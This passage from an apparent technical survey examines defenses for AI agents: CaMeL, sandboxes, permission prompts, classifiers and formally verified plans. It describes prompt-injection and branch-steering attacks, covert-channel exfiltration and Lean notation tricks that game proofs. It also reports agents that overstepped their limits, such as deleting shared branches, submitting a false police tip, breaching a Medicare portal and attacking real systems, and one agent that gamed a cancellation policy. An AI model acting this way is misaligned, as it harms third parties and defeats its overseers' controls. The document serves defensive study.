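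Because of this separation, the planning model has to write code that processes a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these descriptions to their benchmarks' tools. Even then, on a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the restriction seems to hurt better planners less. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or change the prompt.

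### Fixed plans with false inputs

A fixed plan can contain branches, and untrusted data can determine which one runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use the term "branch steering" for an attack that manipulates this choice. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planning model doesn't receive the screen's contents, so it writes a plan with about 40 branches on average to cover events such as a cookie banner appearing. These agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models that run without this separation between planning and screen contents.

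An attacker can exploit such a plan with an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. The isolated model identifies it as a banner, and the agent then clicks on it and opens the attacker's website, following only steps in the original plan. A policy on labels is hard to write here because a click at given coordinates might log in, delete a file or open a link, whereas an email tool has an argument for the recipient. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and using a second model for confirmation, and they designed attacks against both checks.

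Untrusted data can also turn into a trusted request when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and included the summary in its request to a notification agent. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outsider. The instruction didn't affect the first two agents' plans, but the notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

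Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data that moves between agents. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks across five models succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no policies on labels, so they measured hijacked plans, not leaks through a plan that ran as written. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so its results provide no evidence about either defense.

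### Policies written as types

Zhou and colleagues enforce rules through the type system of the programming language Haskell. Their agent acts by writing short Haskell programs, and the compiler checks that every value has the right type before a program runs. Haskell's types also restrict what a program can do. If the developer asks for a program whose result is simply a whole number, the compiler rejects any program that also deletes a file.

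Types can also implement capabilities. In one case study, the function that reads a file accepts only a value of type Path, and only the developer's library can create one. A program that tries to open "/etc/passwd" doesn't compile, because the file name is text, not a Path. The agent can narrow a Path from a folder to something inside it. When it does, the library follows any links and rejects a result outside the original folder. This check is meant to catch the kind of link that led to the September deletion.

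To prevent leaks, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an existing Haskell library. It gives the running program a label that changes with everything the program reads, and it blocks any write that the current label doesn't permit. The agent can have a subagent read untrusted data in isolation and return a sealed result, which leaves the main program's label unchanged. This resembles CaMeL, but the subagent can use tools within the limits of its own label, and the main agent can look at some results before it writes more code. The compiler guarantees that the agent's code uses LIO, which checks the labels as the program runs.

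On the Slack tasks, agents completed 8 to 10 of 21 with this system's policies, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. The system took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model more often. All four models resisted every attack even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues simulated a worse case by making each subagent that read an injected instruction obey it. With policies, none of the 735 attacked runs per model led to a security violation, whereas 114 to 310 injections succeeded without them, depending on the model. The policies also reduced task completion, from a range of 494 to 558 tasks to a range of 294 to 351. The absence of violations follows from how the system works, so it holds only relative to the policies the developer wrote.

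### Releases, covert channels and valid permissions

Many useful tasks require the agent to release something derived from a secret. Suppose a user wants to send an accountant the payroll total. The total is computed from every employee's salary, so the label rule forbids sending it unless the accountant may read them all. Someone has to declassify the total, which means removing or loosening its label. That may be reasonable for a department of 50 people, but in a department of one, the total is that person's salary. Backward reasoning can identify which releases need a decision, but someone still has to make it. Willison warns that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

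A covert channel carries information through something other than the content of a message. Suppose an agent knows a password of eight random lowercase letters, which contains about 37.6 bits of information. An attacker injects an instruction to encode the password by fetching pages from the attacker's website, which has 1,024 pages. Each choice of page conveys 10 bits, so four fetches reveal the whole password, although no address contains any of its letters. A gate can catch this if it labels the choice of page as derived from the password, as FORGE's graph would, but it must then also refuse many harmless fetches. Leaks through timing, or through whether a program finishes, are harder to control. Clarkson and Schneider note that one well-known definition of secure information flow permits leaks through whether a program finishes.

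A capability can't prevent misuse of a right that the agent needs for its task. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a gate that checked each deletion against a token limited to certain files. All 83 of the agents' attempts to delete files outside a token's scope failed, including 34 through symbolic links. But when an agent held a valid token, injected instructions led it to delete files within the scope in 31 of 42 trials. A capability to delete one particular file once would have limited the damage, but its issuer would have needed to know in advance which file the agent should delete.

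## Sandboxes and permission prompts

A policy engine checks only the tool calls that reach it. Once it allows a shell command, that command can start programs that delete files or open network connections without another tool call. The fifth premise is that every consequential action passes the gate, so something has to check these operations too.

Saltzer and Schroeder named this requirement complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A system must check that every access to every object is authorized, including during startup, failure recovery and maintenance, and it must reliably identify the source of each request. They were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

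### What the operating system can refuse

A program normally has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to change a disk or reach a network. A sandbox makes the kernel reject some of these calls. The same limits apply to every process that the program starts, so they cover scripts that nobody has analyzed. The kernel checks each call when the program makes it, so the check uses the actual path or address.

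Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one such sandbox. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap lets a command read most of the disk but write only to certain folders. The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each host's name against a list. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework enforces similar limits.

Suppose a command may write only to the places in a set W and connect only to the hosts in a set H. The sandbox then enforces two conditions:

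- A write or deletion at path p requires p ∈ W.
- A connection to host h requires h ∈ H.

If W contains no protected file, no permitted operation can change one, so no sequence of them can either. "The protected files are unchanged" is therefore an invariant, like the one for the transfer script. But the sandbox enforces this invariant on every program, so the developer doesn't need an effect model for each tool.

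This argument fails if a program outside the sandbox acts on something the command wrote. For example, if a command can edit a startup file, another program may later run it with all of the user's rights. Adding a harmful instruction to the file doesn't itself produce a forbidden state, but the sandbox can't block the later event that does, so working backward rules out the edit as well. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to shell startup files and to Claude Code's own settings, even inside a writable folder. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection for the folder that holds Codex's configuration.

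### Combining a sandbox with prompts

Both products combine a sandbox with permission prompts. The sandbox limits what a command can do, and by default the software asks for approval before a command goes beyond those limits. The starting settings differ:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, which includes the working folder and temporary folders |
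| Network access for sandboxed commands | No hosts at first; each new host needs approval | Off; a command that needs it requires approval |
| Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox setting that hides a password file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. A permission rule can stop the agent from calling a server's tool, but the sandbox doesn't limit what the server does once it is called. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine to put all of this behind one boundary.

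If a connected app's tool is marked as destructive, Codex always asks for approval before calling it. The mark comes from the tool's own description, so this safeguard is only as reliable as the hints discussed earlier.

Complete mediation also applies to startup. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. An administrator who relies on the sandbox has to change a setting so that Claude Code exits instead.

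### One sandbox and three outcomes

Suppose an agent maintains a small shop's website and pays the shop's bills. Its sandbox lets the agent write to the folder "shop" and connect to the bank and to GitHub, a site where developers store code.

The agent can't delete the owner's tax records in another folder, whatever command it uses. A link from "shop" to that folder wouldn't get around this, because the kernel checks the file's real location. The September deletion lacked this protection, but it involved a Windows junction, and Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. Inside "shop", the owner may want the agent to delete old drafts but not the only copy of the price list. The sandbox allows both deletions because they are the same operation in the same folder. It can still stop the agent's commands from changing a backup, which meets part of the second constraint on deletion given earlier.

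For payments, the sandbox can only make the bank reachable or unreachable. If the bank is reachable, the agent can send 60 euros to a supplier or to a fraudster, and the proxy cannot distinguish the two because both use an encrypted connection to the same host. The derived precondition for the daily limit was s + v ≤ 500, but the sandbox has neither the day's total s nor the amount v, so it must either block every payment or allow payments of any size.

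Without a network connection, shell commands can't send the shop's customer list to anyone, and nobody has to track labels on data. But if the agent can reach GitHub, it can upload the list to the shop's private storage there or to a public page. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak.

Passwords are easier to protect than customer data because the agent rarely needs to read them. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder password, which the proxy, acting as a credential broker, replaces with the real one in requests to chosen hosts. The cloud version of Codex provides secrets only during setup and removes them before the agent starts.

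### How often people approve

A permission prompt lets the user say whether they want a particular deletion or payment, which the sandbox can't determine. But this works only if the user reads the prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 percent of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. These figures alone don't show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

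Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. A classifier, a separate model that screens each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But that was true throughout the session, and the share of dangerous commands they refused still fell from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

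The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through.

Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved all commands beginning with "python". That approval covers anything a Python program can do, and it is the kind of remembered answer that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

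A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts because actions inside it don't need approval. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. A second model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and asked the user after the other three, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

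In synthetic tests, this reviewer refused 99.3 percent of actions caused by prompt injections and 90.3 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security and does not check actions inside the sandbox. If the shop's agent tried to delete the price list, neither the sandbox nor the reviewer would stop it.

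Claude Code's classifier has a similar weakness. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not approved overwriting the shared history. The classifier, like the gate in the calendar example, must determine exactly what an approval covers.

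### Sandboxes inside a tool

A sandbox around a whole tool server applies the same limits to every call. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, designed a system at Brown University that sets different limits for each call, even when the tool comes from an unknown developer. It has four steps:

1. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that affects the outside world, such as writing a file. The sandbox receives its limits as part of the call.
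2. A program analyzes the tool's code and lists every kind of effect it may have. It also checks that the sandboxes are in place and that the code can't alter their limits.
3. The user's software receives this list and compares it with the user's policy before each call. It refuses the call if the policy forbids an effect that no sandbox controls.
4. Otherwise it sends the call together with limits for that call, and each sandbox checks the actual operation just before it happens.

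For example, a tool might be described only as writing text to a file when it also sends usage statistics over the network. The analysis finds both effects, so the software can refuse the tool when the user is working on secret code. The user's policy also allows the tool to write only inside the workspace. Analysis alone can't show that every possible write will stay there, because the path is an argument. A sandbox needs to check only the path in the current call.

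Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In the first, the user asks the agent to save a password-like key in a project file and edit a shell startup file. In the harmful version, the agent saves the key in the wrong folder. The second scenario involves the hidden statistics. In the third, the agent publishes a project, which contains a secret key in the harmful version.

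| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases chosen by the system's designers show that the method can work, but not how often it would work. The prototype also received the right policy for each call, so the test didn't include the difficult job of writing one. A complete system would need to prove that a remote server is running the code the program analyzed.

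The prototype analyzes only tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make the analysis easier. It doesn't cover databases, web services or shell commands, which are hard to analyze. For web requests, the sandbox checks only the domain, so it can't distinguish reading a social media post from writing one. It would also allow an incorrect payment if the request went to the permitted bank's domain.

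### Four incidents

Several recent incidents show which premises fail in practice. In one from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a code project) from a shared server. In an example adapted from the log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and it issues a command to delete branches on the server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

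A sandbox that let the agent reach the server would have allowed this deletion. The fourth premise failed, because the software had no exact record of what the user had approved. If B is the set of branches that a command would delete, the derived precondition is

for every protected branch b in B, an unused approval covers the deletion of b.

The user didn't identify a particular branch, so a gate would have refused the command until the user approved a list. The same condition applies to databases, such as the one an agent wiped in April, along with its backups. Anthropic's log also includes an attempt to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

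Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government agency websites, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one submission was an invented tip to the police.

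For the forms, the second premise is the weak one. A web request may only fetch a page, or it may send a tip to a police department, depending on the website. An effect model that treats web access as reading leaves out the second effect. The derived precondition for submitting a form is that someone has approved that form, its contents and its recipient. In an automated test with no one to ask, the gate would have to refuse every submission. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations, which is a coarser condition. It prevents unwanted submissions without requiring a model of any website, but it also rules out tests that need the live web.

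The breach of an Australian Medicare portal would have been harder to prevent with a rule about the user's own files, money and secrets. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending on June 19, Australian time, when it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency responsible that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted data. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but didn't notify the agency until September 10.

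The first premise fails if the list of forbidden states leaves out harm to the owners of other systems. A suitable forbidden state is that the agent has obtained data, or run an operation, that the system's owner has not made available to it. The derived precondition is that no possible result of the request leads to that state. A gate on OpenAI's side couldn't evaluate this exactly without an effect model of the portal's server, but it could enforce a stricter condition by allowing only downloads from a list of published files. A sandbox that allowed every request to the portal's host would not have been enough. Complete mediation also failed at the portal, which gave out non-public data without properly checking the agent's authority.

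The fifth premise failed most clearly in a set of security tests at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Some of them then attacked real systems. Under the derived precondition, a connection was safe only if its destination was part of the test, but nothing enforced this.

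These failures came from a missing boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems in evaluations that ran inside the company's own sandbox tooling, although models did use some misconfigurations. Developers can catch some of these mistakes by having ordinary software try to connect to an outside host before each run, and canceling the run if the connection succeeds. The test has to run in the same environment as the agent, and a failed connection to one host doesn't prove that all the others are unreachable.

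## Proving a plan or a single call safe

A fixed rule has to be right in every situation where an agent might make a call. A proof about one plan or call only has to cover the situation at hand, so it can allow more calls, but each new plan or call needs a new proof.

### An airline plan that skips a check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's whole plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan as a set of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, as in Dijkstra's guarded commands, that tests the results so far.

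In their main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent must first confirm that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old. The model writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since the booking.
3. If the result is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse the request.

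The system, called Soteria, uses the program verifier Dafny to check three properties:

- Tool contracts: at every call, the facts established so far imply the tool's precondition.
- Progress: every state is reachable, and at least one guard is always true, so the plan can't get stuck.
- Policy: every complete path through the plan obeys every specification.

The plan passes the progress check because its two guards cover every possible number of hours. It fails the policy check. The specification for flown flights is

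for every cancellation c, there is an earlier check c′ of the same reservation, and c′ found no flown flights.

The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path. On the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains no check for flown flights, so the specification is false. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed specification to the model, which can add the missing check. The new plan must also refuse the request if the check finds a flown flight, because the specification depends on the check's result.

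This verification works forward from the start of the plan, collecting what each tool's postcondition guarantees. The conditions come from the airline's policy, not from reasoning backward from a forbidden state, and Dafny proves that the plan respects them. Soteria rejects any plan with a loop, so the proof needs no loop invariants.

Because the check covers whole paths, it can require that certain steps happen later. In one benchmark, the agent has to read each file back after writing it, and Soteria rejects any plan with a path that skips this. Soteria could likewise require the calendar agent's plan to include the email to Bob, though the agent might still stop before sending it.

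### The monitor behind the plan

Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of the verified plan as a flowchart, but the agent can still make other calls, for example to look up a second reservation that the customer mentions. A monitor therefore checks every proposed call against the specifications and the calls so far. If the agent tries to cancel without checking whether any flights have been flown, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason, with an instruction to make that check first. The flowchart shows the agent how to continue from there. If the model can't produce a fully verified plan within eight retries, the agent uses the best partly verified one, with a warning about each specification that Dafny couldn't verify.

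He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, and Toolathlon, which has longer tasks involving files and documents. With Soteria, 100 percent of runs obeyed every specification, compared with at most 93 percent for any other method. Soteria's success rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's for each model and benchmark.

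The largest gain was with Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, where success rose from 46.5 to 90.4 percent. Without Soteria, this agent often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57 percent of the tasks that required one, versus 100 percent with Soteria. Much of the gain therefore came from a plan that specified when the agent should act.

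These success rates count only tasks completed without a violation. Without a gate, Opus completed 30.2 percent of Toolathlon tasks, but only 11.6 percent without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the violations were, and a common one was failing to read a file before or after writing it.

Verifying the plan did little to prevent violations. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan and 10 with a verified one. Letting the planner reuse verified plans for standard procedures such as refunds made more plans pass verification, but the model still committed 12 violations. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero. This follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same specifications that He and colleagues used to score the runs.

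Soteria's advantage in success rates also depends on how many attempts the planner gets. In five repeated runs with three retries instead of eight, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 50.8 percent of airline tasks with Soteria and 48.0 percent with AgentSpec, a policy engine, a difference within the margin of error. Soteria cost about four times as much per airline task as running the agent without a gate, because it writes a new plan after each customer message.

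A language model drafted the specifications, and He and colleagues corrected them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They went through each policy clause by clause, but still found wrong or missing specifications while auditing the results. A company using Soteria for the first time can probably expect similar errors.

The specification that He and colleagues wrote for eligible cancellations still seems to have one loophole. It accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading a reservation and then looking it up again. In a run without a gate, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, although He and colleagues write that the policy doesn't permit this workaround.

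### A travel contract with a proof for every call

Ciliberto and colleagues let the agent improvise and require a proof for each call instead. In their travel example, the family and the agency agree on a contract for a three-night trip and a visa. At every moment:

- the agency's agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees;
- the passport has gone to nobody except the consulate;
- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, given by a model that both sides chose as an expert.

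For each proposed call, the gate writes out a statement called the obligation, and the agent must supply a proof of it in Lean. The obligation is the weakest precondition of the call, applied to every state that the agent can't rule out. Let v be what the agent can see, C the contract's conditions, and D(i, s, s′) the effect model, which is true if a call with arguments i may lead from state s to state s′. The obligation is

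for every state s that satisfies C and looks like v: some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C.

Suppose the agent can see bookings of 1,400 euros but not whether a hotel it canceled has kept a 50-euro deposit. The total is either 1,400 or 1,450 euros, so the next booking can cost at most 550 euros if it is to be safe in both cases. If the agent could see that the hotel had returned the deposit, the next booking could cost up to 600 euros.

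The request to send the passport to the address in the injected email fails because the contract allows sending it only to the consulate. The obligation is therefore false, and no correct proof of it exists. The gate also keeps the passport's contents from the agent, so the agent can't paste them into another message.

The gate has to write the proof obligation itself, because an agent that wrote its own could choose something easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents submitting Lean proofs to another system did this by exploiting notation changes, since a redefined symbol can turn the intended statement into one that is trivially true.

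### Calls that a fixed rule would refuse

Suppose a rule enforced the family's budget by capping each night at 600 euros. Three nights would cost at most 1,800 euros, so the rule is safe. But it would block a first night at 900 euros, even if the other two cost 500 each, for a total of 1,900. The obligation allows that first booking because 900 is less than 2,000.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that no safe gate with the same effect model and view of the state can allow a call whose obligation is false. The obligation is therefore the most permissive safe condition for a single call. In this example, though, a policy engine could do equally well without a proof, using a rule like the one for the daily transfer limit.

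Proofs are more useful when no program can decide the condition for every call. For the earlier script of repeated transfers, the agent could supply the loop invariant with its proof, and the gate would only have to check the proof. The guarantee then also depends on the computer running the script exactly as the definitions in the proof describe.

The obligation covers only the next call, so the contract must exclude states that could lead to a forbidden outcome later. Between calls, the gate runs a control routine that can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Someone must prove in advance that this routine preserves the contract whatever happens outside. For the one-phase release agent, the condition "no release is live during a freeze" would fail this test if the routine couldn't stop a rollout. The contract's author would have to exclude rollouts in progress too, as the backward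 computation in supervisory control does.

A safe call can also ruin the task. The agent could spend 1,900 euros on the first night, leaving 100 for the other two nights. The gate holds the agency's 300-euro fee and releases it only after a proof that the trip is booked and the visa granted. Without that proof, it starts a refund by the 30-day deadline. The family would then get the fee back but might still owe the hotel 1,900 euros.

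### Finding the proofs

Checking a proof is usually quick, but finding one can be hard. Lean can prove routine arithmetic automatically, and the agent can pass harder obligations to a separate proving model. A tool's developer can also provide reusable results, such as a proof of a payment's maximum cost. Still, no method can prove every true obligation. The gate refuses any call without a proof, so a safe call that the agent can't prove safe becomes a false block.

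The world can also change while the agent searches, so the agent chooses how many runs of the control routine its proof must allow for. The proof has to cover every state those runs could produce. Allowing for more runs gives the agent more time to search, but the call must then be safe in more states, so fewer calls qualify.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean but haven't measured how often agents find proofs in time or how many useful tasks they complete.

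### Proof-carrying code

The idea of making the untrusted side produce the proof comes from operating systems. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted a kernel to run packet filters, small programs that select network traffic, without trusting whoever wrote them. Each filter came with a proof that it obeyed the kernel's safety rules. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and could then run the filter without further checks. These filters were faster than ones made safe by other methods. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs.

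*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the method in more detail. The computer that will run the program has published safety rules. The program's author and that computer both calculate a condition by working backward through the machine instructions from the postcondition. They apply Hoare's assignment rule to each instruction that changes a register. For each instruction that reads memory, they add the requirement that the program is allowed to read that address. The author supplies the loop invariants and proves the resulting condition, and the computer checks the proof.

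The computer's owner has to trust only the safety rules and the proof checker, so the program doesn't need a signature. If someone alters the program, it passes the check only if the proof is still valid for it, and then it is still safe.

The effect model is less reliable for agents than for packet filters. A filter runs on a processor whose instructions have documented effects, whereas the effects of a hotel booking depend on the systems and conduct of a hotel and a payment company. A filter also needs only one proof for all its runs, while Ciliberto and colleagues require a new proof for each tool call because the state may have changed.

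### Verifying the policy code once

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, avoid repeated proofs by verifying the gate's own code before the agent starts. Suppose a user asks that an agent never send email outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that takes the recipients and returns "allow" or "deny". It also writes constraints for the function, such as a postcondition that if the answer is "allow", every recipient has a company address. The system, VeriGuard, asks the user about ambiguities or chooses the most plausible reading itself, and then tests the function. Finally, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove the Hoare triple

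{precondition} policy function {postcondition}.

If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work. Once the function is ready, VeriGuard runs it before each of the agent's actions.

The proof establishes only that the function meets its constraints. An allowed email could still be harmful, because VeriGuard has no model of the email tool's effects. A language model also writes both the function and the constraints from the same request, so the proof can succeed even if the model misreads the request the same way both times.

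Another weak point comes at run time, when a language model extracts the policy function's arguments from the agent's inputs and outputs. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions to the model, the text gives the recipients of an email as alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson". The extracted list contains dona@example.com, an address that doesn't appear in the text. The verified function would then approve or refuse an address the model guessed. The same model may also read injected instructions, so the fourth premise, that the agent can't forge the gate's facts, is doubtful here.

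On a benchmark of four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate to zero with each of four models, all now old. Without it, the rate was between 49.9 and 63.7 percent. Asking a language model whether each action obeyed the policy also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40.2 to 68.3 percent of their tasks with this simpler check, compared with 57.1 to 85.1 percent with VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks had already fallen to zero before they added formal verification, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what the proof contributes.

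How VeriGuard responded to a violation mattered more. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 44.6 percent of their tasks when VeriGuard stopped a forbidden tool call without an explanation. When it only told the agent which policy the call violated and asked for a new plan, agents completed 62.1 percent, but 11.9 percent of attacks succeeded. When it stopped the call and explained why, agents completed 63.3 percent and no attacks succeeded.

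### Who answers for the assumptions

All three designs produce a real proof, but the proofs cover different things and depend on different people:

| | Soteria | Ciliberto and colleagues | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Every path through one plan | Every modeled result of one call | The code of the policy function |
| Who has to make it succeed | The model that writes the plan | The agent that proposes the call | The model that writes the function |
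| What it assumes | The tools keep their contracts, and the specifications match the policy | The effect models and records match the world, the contract expresses what the parties want, and the agent can't bypass the gate | The constraints match the user's request, and the extracted arguments are right |
| Who checks the assumptions | People review the specifications, and the monitor checks each tool's result | The parties review the contract, and they decide who answers for each remaining assumption | The user reviews the constraints |

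Soteria is the only one of the three that routinely tests its tool contracts during a task. If a result violates a tool's postcondition, Soteria stops the run because the proof relied on a contract that was wrong. By then the call has already happened. The test examines only what the tool returns, so it would miss a calendar tool that updated the event correctly but also sent the user's private note to the attendees.

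Ciliberto and colleagues propose listing every assumption before the parties sign. For each one, the parties can prove it, name someone responsible for it, reduce the risk through tests or monitoring, or accept the risk. For example, the payment company could be responsible for its promise not to charge more than the authorized amount, and the gate's operator for keeping the agent isolated. If the payment company later changed who could use its credentials, the list would show which contracts needed another review. Naming a responsible party doesn't make an assumption true, however. If the company charges too much, it may have to pay compensation, but it has still exceeded the family's limit.

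The parties have to review the contract themselves, because a proof can't do it for them. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. Every booking could then come with a correct proof, and the family's trip could still be useless. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a model could search for such outcomes and show them to the parties before they sign, but they haven't tested this.

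Data can bypass the gate through the agent's own model. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything in the prompt, and there is no tool call for the gate to refuse. The parties therefore have to treat the company as a recipient of whatever the agent reads, or run the model where the company can't access the data.

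## Conditions that no exact rule captures

*What Can Be Enforced?* describes an email and payments assistant with three rules. It may not send any recipient more than a fixed sum per day, it may not send anything after the user revokes its access, and it may not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A gate can enforce the first two exactly by keeping running totals and recording the revocation. The third requires reading each email and deciding whether it contains personal information.

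Conditions can resist exact rules for several reasons, and better modeling removes only some of them.

### Words that need interpretation

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. Code that only looked for a mention of a conflict would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed. Lawyers similarly distinguish rules, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is settled only when someone judges what a person did.

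A developer can often replace a standard with a stricter rule. The calendar agent's specification did this by making an appointment's details private to everyone not attending it, although this causes some false blocks. But no list of private fields can match the ordinary meaning of "private", even in principle. An email mentioning that a colleague has stopped drinking wine and will be away from March may reveal a pregnancy, even though it contains no field that a developer would have marked as private.

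Most attacks that get past good exact rules depend on the meaning of text. Tiffany and colleagues found that this was true of 82 percent of the attacks that Sapien's rules failed to exclude on AgentDojo, and 84 percent on a benchmark of longer tasks. The agent had usually written the text itself. These figures assume that an attacker can fool every language model that reads untrusted text. One attack goal, which is only to make the agent output a certain sentence, accounted for 36 percent of the successful attacks on AgentDojo.

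### What the user wanted

If a user asks an agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one of them is an attacker. If the user names the wrong file to delete, Sapien permits the deletion because it matches the request.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) treats an agent's permission to use a resource as something a program can look up in a set, but argues that a program needs a model of meaning to decide whether an action still serves the user's goal. Better records help with part of this problem, and could have prevented the payments to a familiar but wrong payee described earlier. In the case of the two Bobs, the user can supply the missing fact. A request such as "handle my inbox" is harder, because the user may have no preference about a particular email until it comes up, which leaves the gate with no fact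 to look up.

### Harm from calls that are each permitted

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes an agent that has to summarize the issues in one engineering project but holds a credential that covers far more. Such an agent can go beyond its task without malice or disobedience, by retrieving information and then acting on it. For example, the credential would let it read about a security flaw in a second project and then post that information in a summary that outside contractors can see.

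Better modeling solves this case. The developer can narrow the credential to one project, or the gate can track where the summary's contents came from. The daily transfer limit likewise catches a series of payments when each is small enough to pass on its own.

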